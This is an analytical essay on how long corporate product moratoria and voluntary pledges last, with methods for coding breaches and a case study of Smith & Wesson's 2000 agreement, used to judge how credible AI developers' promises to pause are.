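# How long corporate product moratoria last, and what that suggests about AI developers' promises to pause

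## Promises to pause AI development and why past moratoria bear on them

Several companies that build advanced artificial intelligence have publicly said that they would stop, or at least slow down, if their safety measures fell behind what their systems can do. Such a promise is hardest to keep when a company's safeguards fall short, its rivals continue, and stopping would mean losing revenue and falling behind them. Legislators must decide whether they can rely on the promise or need a law, and rival companies must decide whether to match it. Both need to estimate how likely the company is to stop.

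A product moratorium is a company's public promise not to make, sell or release a product, or not to sell it to certain customers. Companies in other industries have promised not to sell guns without new safeguards, seeds that grow sterile crops, or face recognition software to police. Only some of these promises lasted.

### What a pause would stop

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability yet reached, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. A company can halt work on a new model at any of several stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns from an enormous body of data. Once training ends, employees can use the model within the company, often to help build the next one. Release to customers usually comes last. A pause pledge is a developer's promise to stop training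 or releasing more capable models if its safeguards are inadequate, and the pledge's trigger is the condition that brings it into effect.

In 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also disclosed that the company had postponed the general release of new models until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another model while it strengthened its monitoring (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

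Companies give up more in some of these halts than in others. A company that holds back a release loses sales but can still use the model internally, which was quite valuable by late 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers attributed much of the gain to help from AI itself, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company that halts internal use loses that help. A company that halts training probably gives up the most, because it also delays later models.

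Contracts also make a pause more expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of frontier AI, cites an estimate that Anthropic entered agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, with much of the commitment extending years ahead. Anthropic presumably owes much of that money whether or not it uses the computers for training. A pause could also weaken the company's position against its rivals. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and ABC News also reported his view that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

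Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading less than two weeks earlier, closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced the delay. One day's price is weak evidence that markets don't always punish restraint. Traders may also have been reacting to rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption, which Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* had circulated over the same weekend. The delay also did not test a pledge to pause. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it, and the company chose its timing and length and kept the option of extending it if progress by January was not satisfactory.

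### Why stopping alone is hard

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. They wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Economists call this a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all acted, but each would lose by acting alone, so nobody acts.

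Suppose that two companies, A and B, each choose whether to stop or continue, and score the outcomes in arbitrary units that count both profit and safety.

| | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Both companies would rather both stop (3 each) than both continue (1 each). But A gets more by continuing, whether B stops (4 rather than 3) or continues (1 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both continue and get 1 each. A promise to stop doesn't change this if there is no penalty for breaking it, because the company that made it would still gain by continuing.

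Suppose instead that racing ahead alone is worth only 2, because a lone winner would still have to live with a dangerous technology. Now A does best to stop if B stops (3 against 2) and to continue if B continues (1 against 0), so A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. If A thinks B will stop with probability *p*, stopping yields 3*p* on average and continuing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so A should stop only when *p* is above one half. In this version, a believable promise from B is worth something to both of them.

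Which version is closer to the truth depends partly on how much the companies fear the outcome. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that each choose a speed of development at every moment, from a full pause to a full-speed race, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. When the firms are level, both pause unless their capabilities are too far above what safety research can handle, in which case they race. But racing by both firms remains an equilibrium, meaning that neither gains by changing course alone, even when safety research moves almost as fast as development can. A pause is therefore possible in this model but not guaranteed.

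*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies going through a takeoff, a period of very rapid AI advance. The takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule. Catastrophe is also more likely if they race, and when competition for commercial prizes is the first factor removed, more than 90 percent of that added risk disappears. These figures are outputs of a calibrated model, not measurements. Still, if commercial rivalry causes most of the added risk, the moratoria of gunmakers and seed companies are relevant to AI, because those companies faced commercial rivalry too.

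### Four kinds of restraint

People use "pause" for arrangements that bind a company in different ways, and a forecast for one kind can be badly wrong for another.

- Unilateral restraint is what one company undertakes whether or not its competitors do the same. Anthropic said it would try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.
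- Conditional restraint takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Under the policy that Anthropic adopted in 2023, a model that passed certain levels of capability required stricter safeguards, an "if-then" design that Anthropic (2026) described when it revised the policy.
- Collective restraint rests on several companies undertaking the same thing together. On September 29, 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety standards that CBS News covered in *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), though the accord is not a pause.
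- Legally required restraint leaves the company no lawful choice. Senator Bernie Sanders has pushed for a law that would force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

The kinds overlap. A pause pledge is conditional by definition and usually also unilateral, since one company makes it without waiting for the others. A company can also promise to stop on the condition that its rivals stop too. In the second version of the two-company example, a cautious company would want to make that promise.

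Antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, so the legal risk of a pause depends on how it comes about. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) analyzes several proposals for pausing. A company that pauses entirely on its own has made no agreement, so a key element of a violation is missing. A pause required by law is not a violation either. An understanding among rivals to pause together carries more legal risk, though it would do the most to solve the problem in the table. One proposal tries to avoid that risk by having each developer sign a separate contract with a shared auditor. The auditor tests all the developers' models, and each developer commits to pause certain work if one of its own models fails.

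Amodei also distinguishes pausing from what he calls pacing. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress" but taking enough time to make models safe and letting outsiders confirm it (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He later called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", while adding that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). This is a conditional promise of a sort, but outsiders cannot check whether its condition has been met, because the condition is a belief held by whoever makes the promise.

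### Forecasting from past promises

One way to judge a company's promise is to study the company, including its leaders' statements, the wording of its policy and the makeup of its board. Another is to look first at how similar promises have usually turned out. The past cases similar enough to forecast from are called the reference class, and the base rate is how often the outcome in question occurred among them. The forecaster starts from the base rate and then adjusts for the particulars of the case.

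If, hypothetically, companies had kept four of ten past promises that became expensive to keep, the starting estimate for a new promise would be 40%. A forecaster might raise it if outsiders could quickly detect a breach, or lower it if the company had more money at stake than the earlier ones did. These adjustments require judgment, and careful forecasters will make them differently. But they all start from the same number, and anyone who arrives at 90% has to explain why this company is so unlike the others.

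Stated intentions are poor evidence that a company will keep a pledge, because every pledge includes them, even those that are later broken. Knowing that the speaker is honest doesn't help much either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, notes that companies may sincerely mean to put safety first and still face pressure from shareholders to cut corners. The leaders who made the promise may also have left by the time it falls due.

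*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) recounts how the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chair of Google DeepMind all endorsed slower development within nine hours on a single Saturday in September 2026. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise their words would look like a bid to shape regulation in their own favor. Whether or not his suspicion was right, he was asking for the right kind of evidence, since the companies had so far only stated intentions. Eleven weeks later Anthropic announced its six-week delay, which is stronger evidence than the September essay but is still only one delay by one company, on terms it set itself.

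The method can also mislead, partly because ten cases are very few. If the companies in the invented class kept four promises out of ten, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate would run from about 12% to 74%. Reclassifying one broken promise as kept would raise the base rate by ten points, so the rules for coding cases need to be settled before anyone counts. The choice of class matters even more. Adding ten promises that companies had no reason to break, all of them kept, would raise the rate from 40% to 70% without any change in how companies behave under pressure. A well-defined class can also be irrelevant to AI developers. A manufacturer that gives up one product usually has others to sell, whereas a frontier developer that stops training is holding back what its whole business depends on.

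### Two views of voluntary promises

On one view, companies abandon voluntary pledges whenever keeping them puts them at a disadvantage, and the character of the people in charge has little to do with it. *Who Can Say No?* similarly argues that a company which pauses while the rest continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier without making the world safer. Some of the best support for this view comes from the companies themselves. When Anthropic withdrew its own pause commitment in February 2026, an executive said, according to Semafor, that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Legislators can't rely much on a pledge that holds only until a rival moves ahead.

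The other view is that some pledges last for decades, so it is more useful to study which terms and settings helped them survive. Seed companies promised in 1999 not to sell sterile seeds, and those promises still stand. It may matter whether the promise is precise, whether outsiders can see a breach, and whether customers or governments would punish one. Amodei argues for what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which careful conduct attracts recruits and customers and so pushes rivals to copy it. Restraint can then offset some of its own costs. He has an obvious interest in believing this, but the share price on November 30 is at least consistent with his argument.

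The two views are harder to tell apart than they look, because someone who holds the first can explain any pledge that lasted by saying that the company gave up nothing to keep it. If every lasting pledge is explained this way, the view becomes true by definition. A fair test would first judge what the company stood to lose by keeping each promise, using separate evidence such as whether the product was ready and whether customers wanted it, and only then look at whether the company kept its word.

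## Deciding what counts as a moratorium, a breach and an end

To judge what a promise cost a company before looking at how it turned out, a researcher needs a coding scheme, a set of rules for recording every case under the same few entries. For promises not to sell a product, the hardest entries to fill in are whether keeping the promise cost the company anything and when the promise ended.

### Recording the promise

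The coder first copies the company's exact words and their date from the original announcement, because news reports paraphrase and companies edit their web pages. The coder then records which product and customers the promise covers, any expiry date or trigger, and who judges compliance. It may be unclear, for example, whether a promise not to sell a device to police also covers leases, free trials and sales through a distributor. The coder should note such ambiguities at the start, before a disputed sale gives people a reason to prefer one reading.

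A statement counts as a moratorium only if it rules out something that outsiders could recognize if it happened, so "We take misuse seriously" does not qualify. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines eight loosely worded commitments that AI companies made to the US government from 2023 on. To make them checkable, it splits them into 30 yes-or-no questions, each built on a verbatim excerpt, and applies these to the public documents of 16 companies. The average score was 53%, with scores ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI.

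A zero in that study meant that the scorers had not found enough public evidence, so a company that did nothing got the same score as one that did the work without publicizing it. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model), but companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security. A scheme for classifying moratoria therefore needs an "unknown" category separate from "broken".

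A company usually judges for itself whether it has kept its commitment. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody set up a way to monitor the White House commitments. People who relied on a voluntary commitment normally can't sue over it, and *Legal Accountability for Corporate Targets* describes companies as free to abandon one whenever they like.

### Whether keeping it cost anything

A company that promises not to sell a product it cannot yet make gives up nothing by keeping the promise. Its record therefore tells us very little about what it would do with a finished product, a waiting customer and a rival already selling. A tested pledge is one that at some point meant giving up sales, because the product was ready and customers wanted it. Evidence of readiness and demand can come from working prototypes, the company's earlier sales, rivals' sales or public tenders.

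When a promise was first tested also matters. Suppose a carmaker promises in 2000 never to sell a car without a steering wheel, builds its first roadworthy car without one in 2018, and drops the promise in 2019. The promise lasted nineteen years, but the carmaker had a car it might be tempted to sell for only the last of them.

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, a collection of historical case studies, uses a similar but wider criterion. It covers cases where someone could have expected substantial value from pursuing a technology but held back because of the harm to others. This includes decisions not to develop something at all, which makes the criterion useful for AI, since a promise to stop training is a promise not to develop. If an untested pledge made a company close a funded research program, that deserves a note.

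Political scientists had this argument about treaties in the 1990s. Some observed that states mostly comply with their agreements and concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied with a story about a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has hurt the district's orchestras. The board member compares their concerts with those in a district that made no cuts and finds few mistakes in either place. But the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, so high compliance may only show that they sign undemanding ones.

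Their remedy was to measure a treaty's depth, the difference between what it requires and what the state would have done without it. In their model of two states that each start with 100% tariffs, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits as the agreed cuts get larger. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to hold both sides to a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. A company that breaks a unilateral pledge, by contrast, often faces no organized retaliation. If anything, that makes it more important to ask how much a pledge demanded before giving a company credit for keeping it.

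### How a promise stops

Once the coder has settled the test, the remaining entries are when the promise stopped, how, and why. The table gives seven possible outcomes.

| Outcome | What the coder must find | Effect on the recorded duration |
|---|---|---|
| Open withdrawal | A public statement that the promise no longer applies | Ends on that date |
| Narrowing | New wording, or a new reading of the old wording, that permits some sales the promise used to forbid | Two possible end dates |
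| Disputed breach | A sale that critics call a violation and the company does not | Two possible end dates |
| Replacement by law | A law that takes over the same ground | Observation stops without a failure |
| Expiry on its own terms | The date or trigger in the original wording arrives | Promise kept in full |
| Obsolescence | Nobody wants the product any more, or the company has left the business | Observation stops without a failure |
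| Still in force | A recent confirmation and no known sale | Minimum duration only |

A promise to wait one year that lapses after one year lasted as long as the company said it would, and coding it as a failure would penalize companies for naming a date. A pledge still in force is a censored case, meaning that its final duration is unknown but at least as long as the time so far. Replacement by law is not always a neutral ending, because a company that finds its promise expensive may lobby for a law so that its rivals have to stop too. The coder should record any such lobbying.

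A breach may be disputed because the facts are unclear, as with Amazon's face recognition software and the FBI, or because both sides accept the facts but disagree about what the promise covered. The coder should not side with either party without strong evidence, and should calculate the duration both with and without the breach.

Companies sometimes stop mentioning a promise. Finnair announced in 2017 that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions by about 17% from 2013 levels by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention that target when 2020 came, and it had set two new ones for 2025 and 2045. It is even harder to decide when an open-ended promise not to sell something has ended, because the company's silence doesn't cancel it. It is safest to treat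 such a promise as censored on the last date the company confirmed it, unless a later sale turns up.

The coder should record the company's stated reason for a change separately from what happened just before it, such as a rival's launch or a new chief executive. The scholars whom Downs and colleagues criticized attributed most violations to ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or events outside anyone's control. The list of possible causes should include these as well as competition, because a vague promise broken by accident shows little about how companies respond to rivals.

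### How narrowing turns ten years into two

Marlow Instruments, an invented company, makes a device that detects people through walls. In January 2010 it promises not to sell the device to any police force. The device works and several forces want it, so the promise is tested from the first day. In January 2012 Marlow announces that "police force" means only city police, and starts selling to border guards. In January 2020 it withdraws the rest of the promise.

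A coder who counts narrowing as an end records that the pledge lasted two years, while one who waits for open withdrawal records ten. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a pledge still in force will end. The crudest estimate from this single case is one in two if narrowing counts as an end, and one in ten if only open withdrawal does. At those rates, a new promise has a 13% or a 73% chance of lasting three years.

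Neither coder has made a mistake. The two-year figure measures how long Marlow refused every sale its original words forbade, and the ten-year figure measures how long the promise restrained it at all. The two-year figure matters more to someone who wants to know whether an AI developer will really stop when its trigger is met. But it also matters how many sales the narrowing allowed. If border guards made up 5% of the demand, it would be misleading to say the promise ended in 2012, but if they made up 80%, very little of it was left. The coder should record both dates and the rough share of the forbidden sales that each change allowed.

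Companies sometimes narrow their promises, and some do it openly. *Behind schedule* discusses BP's announcement in February 2023 that it would cut its oil and gas production by 25% rather than 40% by 2030. Radisson Hotels promised in 2019 to stop using eggs from caged hens by 2025, and later removed the deadline, according to campaigners quoted in Wicked Leeks' *Cracking progress on cage-free eggs while others fall fowl of commitments*. The promise remained, but Radisson could no longer miss its deadline.

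Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, offers a usable test of when a change of wording matters. A change is material if it alters the promise's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strongly they are bound, what they must disclose, or what follows from a result. Zhu applied the test to AI developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will decide whether a model is too dangerous to train or release. Across twelve pairs of successive versions, 306 existing commitments changed materially, and 230 of those changes (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the main document.

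Many of the changes were hard to see. For eight of the twelve revisions, the company gave some account of what it had changed. Those accounts left out 64% of the material changes by a strict standard, and 30% by a lenient one that accepts a mention of the general type of commitment. For example, Google DeepMind dropped the figure "2x" from a threshold for how much a model speeds up research, while its announcement described the capability levels as "sharpened".

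In Zhu's reliability checks, two language models that had not done the original coding agreed almost perfectly with Zhu's codes on whether a change was material, scoring 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement. On whether the company had announced the change, they scored about 0.6, below the 0.667 that the method's inventor requires even for tentative conclusions. No human other than Zhu coded the documents, so the agreement shows that readers can apply the rules consistently but not whether the rules are right. Still, the difference in agreement suggests recording what changed separately from whether the company announced it.

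A change in wording also doesn't always mean a change in conduct. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public documents. It adds that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can hardly tell adaptation from weakening.

### One set of promises, three rates of compliance

The largest study of corporate promises to use comparable outcome categories is *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025), which followed 1,041 firms with emissions targets that ended in 2020. The study used the firms' own yearly reports to CDP, an organization that collects climate data from companies, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the relevant emissions. A target counted as achieved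 if the firm reported reaching it, failed if the firm's final report in 2021 showed it unmet, and disappeared if the firm stopped reporting on it before then without having met it. Of the 1,041 firms, 633 achieved their targets, 88 failed, and 320 had targets that disappeared.

The treatment of disappeared targets changes the share of firms that kept their promises by 27 points, from 88% if these targets are left out to 61% if they all count as broken. Firms' disclosed emissions show that 63.2% of the absolute targets that disappeared would have been missed. If the same share held for all 320 disappeared targets, about 72% of the whole sample met their targets.

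Jiang and colleagues found no significant reaction in share prices, media sentiment or environmental ratings when firms failed to meet their targets, although announcing the targets had earlier improved sentiment and ratings. The press covered only 3 of the 88 failures and none of the disappearances. A coder who searched newspapers for broken promises would have missed nearly all of them.

### Which promises get into the sample

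*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas on Verfassungsblog, argues that people remember failed arms control but largely forget the weapons nobody built, so restraint looks rarer than it was. The emissions data show that successes can also get more attention than failures. Journalists reported on 48 of the 633 successes (8%) and 3 of the 88 failures (3%), and all twelve firms that issued press releases about their results had succeeded. Famous failures probably make large, controversial promises look weaker than they are, while minor promises look stronger because their failures go unnoticed.

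Companies also hold back products without saying so, which leaves no promise to code. A sample of public pledges therefore understates how often companies restrain themselves. Maas makes the same point about the essay's long list of abandoned technologies, which covers only documented cases. But not every abandoned product is a case of restraint. The essay attributes the early decline of electric cars partly to a view of petrol cars as more masculine, but poor batteries explain it at least as well.

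Firms tend to promise what looks easy to deliver, which pushes the estimate up, and those with the most to lose from a pledge will often not make one. Jiang and colleagues found that firms with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than other firms reporting to CDP. *Corporate net zero targets* compared firms that adopted long-term climate targets with firms that did not, and found little evidence that adopting one leads to large or immediate emissions cuts. Restricting the sample to tested pledges removes only part of this bias, because a company may also promise only where it expects the test to be mild.

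Counting pledges made together as separate cases makes the rate look more certain than it is, though it doesn't push the rate in any particular direction. Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023 and eight more joined that September, under the same political pressure and with nearly the same text, so they shouldn't count as fifteen independent cases. A standard correction divides the number of cases in a group, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their outcomes. Three pledges made in the same week are worth about 1.2 independent ones if the correlation is 0.8, and about 1.9 if it is 0.3. Nobody knows the true correlation in a small sample, so it is wise to try several values.

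The best way to guard against a biased sample is to search particular industries and years for announced promises, then trace what happened to each one. A list built from cases people remember will over-represent those with memorable outcomes.

### Choosing what to compare with

Even with a complete list, the forecaster must still decide which promises resemble the new one. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* describes how a proposition's probability can change depending on how one classifies it, and argues that the problem affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

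Reported compliance with voluntary corporate promises varies between studies. The emissions study gives a rate of 61% to 88%, while the White House study gives an average of 53% for publicly documented compliance. Campaigners who track promises to stop using eggs from caged hens report 92% for those due by 2024, according to Sarfas (2025), in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%*. This figure counts companies, and according to a comment on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, it could overstate progress because large egg buyers may comply less often than small ones. The campaigners may also have raised the rate by checking on companies and publicly naming those that fall behind.

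None of these reference classes gives a good base rate for a pause in AI development, because they mostly cover promises to do something by a deadline, not promises to leave a profitable product unsold. A forecaster should choose the class by features visible on the day of the announcement, such as whether the product was ready and whether rivals had promised the same. Stricter criteria give a closer match but fewer cases. Only a handful of pledges involved a public promise, a finished product, willing customers and a competitor free to sell to them.

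## The Smith and Wesson agreement of March 2000

Smith & Wesson, then the largest handgun maker in the United States, made one of those few pledges. On March 17, 2000, it promised federal, state and local governments that it would add new safeguards to its guns and sell them only through dealers who followed new rules. No other gunmaker joined. The company's sales fell by more than a third over the following year, and by August 2001 the federal government was no longer enforcing the agreement.

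### The lawsuits and the secret talks

In the late 1990s American cities began suing gunmakers much as states had sued tobacco companies. New Orleans sued first, in October 1998, arguing that Smith & Wesson sold guns without locks or other safety devices and that the resulting violence had cost the city millions of dollars. Dozens of cities followed, according to Smoking Gun's *The Smith & Wesson Agreement*, a history that draws heavily on the memoir of Andrew Cuomo, then secretary of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). In December 1999 Cuomo said that HUD was considering its own suit on behalf of 3,191 public housing authorities. President Clinton said the next day that the purpose was to change how gunmakers marketed their products, not to get money from them. Cuomo thought any one of the suits could bankrupt the industry.

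A HUD lawyer called five gunmakers, and only Ed Shultz, Smith & Wesson's chief executive, agreed to talk. Shultz insisted on secrecy, so the two sides met at airports and in a seldom-used room at the US Mint. Hausman reported in the trade magazine *Small Arms Review* in September 2000 that Shultz at first told one of the government's young lawyers that the proposal would not happen in the lawyer's lifetime, even if it was a long one. In February Shultz brought Paul Jannuzzo, general counsel of the rival maker Glock, into the talks. Glock left in early March because Shultz thought "smart guns", which fire only for an authorized user, were technically feasible and Jannuzzo did not.

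Tomkins, the British conglomerate that owned Smith & Wesson, was planning to sell the company. Hausman reports that in mid-March Tomkins pressed Shultz to get the company out of its legal trouble. Shultz and the officials settled the terms in five hours on March 15. Shultz later conceded that the deal amounted to "government extortion", but also called it the company's best chance of surviving.

### What the company promised and what it got

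The table gives the main terms, taken from NRA-ILA's *Settlement Document* (2000), a copy of the agreement published by the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association (NRA).

| Subject | Promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Locks | An external lock with every gun, then a built-in one | 60 days, then 24 months |
| Child safety | A design that a child under six cannot readily fire | 12 months |
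| Magazines | No newly designed pistol that accepts older magazines of more than ten rounds | Immediate |
| Smart guns | 2% of gun revenue for research, then the technology in all new designs | 36 months |
| Dealers | Sales only through dealers who accept a code of conduct | Mostly immediate |
| Oversight | A five-member commission with power to inspect the company and its dealers | None stated |

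Much of the burden fell on dealers, who had not signed the agreement. They had to carry $1 million of liability insurance where it was available, lock up their guns at night, and sell only to customers who had passed a safety course or exam. A customer who bought several handguns could take one home immediately but had to wait 14 days for the rest. Smith & Wesson would stop supplying dealers whose guns turned up in crimes unusually often. Cities and counties would appoint two of the five commissioners, and the states, the federal firearms bureau and the company would appoint one each, so the company could easily be outvoted.

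The agreement also had two competitor clauses, terms that make a company's obligations depend on what its rivals do. If the eight largest sellers agreed to put smart-gun technology in all their guns, Smith & Wesson would do the same. It would also adopt any stricter reforms that other makers accepted, if those makers and Smith & Wesson together had at least half of US handgun sales. Both clauses could only add to Smith & Wesson's obligations, and the company had no right to relax its promises if its rivals refused to join.

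In return, the governments that signed promised to drop their suits and not to bring similar ones. HUD (2000) named eleven cities and counties that signed initially, and at least 15 of the 29 then suing the industry agreed to drop the company from their suits. Cuomo also recruited governments to give preference, when buying police weapons, to makers that adopted the new standards. By June, officials from more than 411 governments had pledged to do so, according to HUD's *Cuomo and Street Announce Philadelphia Joins Communities Dropping Lawsuits* (2000). The pledge covered only comparable guns at a comparable price.

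The agreement protected Smith & Wesson from lawsuits less than it appeared to. About half the cities continued their suits. The company wrote in its annual report, *Form 10-KSB* (2002), that nine of the eleven original local signatories had suits pending when they signed, and that none of the nine had dismissed its suit in the way the agreement required. HUD had counted 17 local governments as having dropped their suits by June 2000, but it was probably counting public announcements, while the company was counting court orders.

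### How buyers and dealers punished the company

The NRA's chief lobbyist called the deal a "futile act of craven self-interest" in NRA-ILA's *NRA Condemns Smith & Wesson Sell-Out* (2000). Smoking Gun says the NRA started the boycott that followed. But *How the NRA nearly put Smith & Wesson out of business*, a 2018 *Washington Post* article, says that the NRA did not specifically call for a boycott and that other gun groups organized it. One of them, Gun Owners of America, nicknamed the company "Clinton & Wesson".

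Dealers had practical as well as political reasons to drop the brand. A Florida dealer with about 1,000 guns told *The Wall Street Journal* that he couldn't afford a vault large enough to hold them. RSR, a wholesaler and Smith & Wesson's biggest customer, said it could not follow the terms the company had agreed to, Reason's *Gun Dealers* recounted that April. A shop could avoid all the new rules by dropping Smith & Wesson and selling Glocks or Berettas instead. By the end of March, according to the *Post*, one of the country's largest gun wholesalers had stopped carrying the company's handguns.

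Connecticut's attorney general, Richard Blumenthal, suspected rival gunmakers of organizing the retaliation, and several states opened antitrust investigations. The gunmakers replied that retailers were acting on their own. In June Smith & Wesson said it would stop making guns for most of July, blaming the usual summer lull and consumers' reaction to the agreement.

Smith & Wesson's net sales fell 37%, from $112.0 million in the year to April 2000 to $70.7 million in the next, according to the audited accounts filed by Saf-T-Hammer (2001), the company that bought it. This supports later writers, who often say that sales fell by nearly 40%. *Scottsdale-based Saf-T-Hammer buys Smith & Wesson from British owner*, a press report from May 2001, says the gunmaker's marketing director put the drop at roughly half, but the accounts don't support that for the year as a whole. The largest customer's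 share of sales fell from 17% to 11%, so its purchases fell from about $19 million to $8 million.

The boycott did not cause the whole decline. ABC News' *Falling Sales Concern Gun Industry* reported in May 2001 that handgun sales were falling nationwide, and that sales at one of Georgia's largest gun shops were down about 20% on the year. If the whole market had fallen by 20%, Smith & Wesson would have lost about $22 million of sales without the boycott, and the agreement would account for only $19 million of the $41 million drop. One shop is a poor guide to a national market, but the 37% fall in Smith & Wesson's sales is best read as an upper limit on the boycott's effect. The company's sales rose by only 8% in the year to April 2002, after it had changed hands, although RSR was again its largest commercial distributor.

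*Smoking Gun* describes Shultz's departure in the fall of 2000 as an ouster. At the time, Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson President Named* (2000) reported only that George Colclough had succeeded him and that Shultz would remain president of Murray, a mower maker that Tomkins had just sold. The boycott may well have led to his removal, but the AP report doesn't establish that.

In May 2001 Tomkins sold Smith & Wesson for $15 million to Saf-T-Hammer, a small Arizona company that made trigger locks. Tomkins had paid $112.5 million in 1987, according to Associated Press' *Smith & Wesson bites the bullet*. Comparing the two prices exaggerates the boycott's damage. Saf-T-Hammer also guaranteed $30 million that Smith & Wesson owed Tomkins, according to its *8-K* (2001), and it took over a company still facing many lawsuits. In 1997 Tomkins had also taken a $73.8 million dividend in the form of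 a debt, which reduced the value of the shares. The boycott did not cause the sale either, because Tomkins was already disposing of the division in which Smith & Wesson was the last remaining business, according to its statement in The Auto Channel (2001).

### Why no other maker signed

Glock came closest to signing. On March 20 it was considering nearly 90% of the agreement in exchange for legal protection, according to CNN's *Gun manufacturer Glock mulls government settlement* (2000), but it refused a day later. Jannuzzo told the Associated Press that the oversight commission was "more powerful than any regulatory agency" and that Glock would never accept it (*Glock refuses to sign voluntary gun-control deal*, 2000).

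Beretta's general counsel explained the company's objections to the agreement in NRA-ILA's *Beretta Statement On The S&W Agreement* (2000). Three of the five commissioners would come from governments that were suing or threatening to sue gunmakers. Requiring dealers to buy insurance would create a pool of money for future plaintiffs, and settling would encourage similar suits. Beretta, Glock and five other makers joined the industry's trade association in suing Cuomo and other officials over the plan to favor cooperative makers in police purchases.

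These makers objected to the terms, but the presidential election also gave them a reason to wait. Thirteen states, including Texas, where George W. Bush was governor, had already barred cities from suing gunmakers. In early May 2000, news reports said that gunmakers had stopped negotiating and would wait to see whether Bush won. Cuomo said in a HUD statement (HUD 2000) that the makers saw no reason to settle if a President Bush would give them immunity. The officials made the same point in HUD's *Cuomo, Blumenthal, and Hahn Criticize Bush for Silent Support of Gun Industry* (2000). Cuomo and his allies were campaigning against Bush, so they had a motive to tell the story this way, but the incentive they described was real.

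If signing would end the lawsuits completely, a gun maker should sign when it expects the lawsuits to cost more than a boycott. The possibility that a new president will secure immunity raises this threshold, because the lawsuits might then end even if the maker doesn't sign. If the probability of immunity is *q* and a boycott would cost *B*, the maker should sign only if it expects the lawsuits to cost more than *B*/(1 − *q*) without immunity. Smith & Wesson's gross profit fell by about $23 million in the year after it signed. Using that figure for *B*, a maker that saw an even chance of immunity should have signed only if it expected the lawsuits to cost more than about $46 million without immunity. This calculation is still too favorable to signing, because about half of the cities kept suing Smith & Wesson after it signed.

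### How the agreement lapsed

Bush took office in January 2001. That month Schakowsky (2001), a member of Congress who wanted him to keep the agreement, warned that gunmakers opposed to it had already dropped lawsuits because they expected him to reverse the policy. *HUD Not Enforcing S&W Agreement* summarizes an August 1 *Wall Street Journal* report that a HUD official had acknowledged the agency was not enforcing the agreement. Smith & Wesson said it had heard nothing from HUD and was still a defendant in many of the suits.

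In its 2002 annual report, the company said that it did not consider the agreement legally binding and that HUD had informally confirmed it would not try to enforce it. If a court disagreed, the company expected its handgun sales to suffer, particularly because no competitor was under similar restrictions. Smith & Wesson and the city of Boston had also rescinded a separate settlement, and a court dismissed Boston's claims for good.

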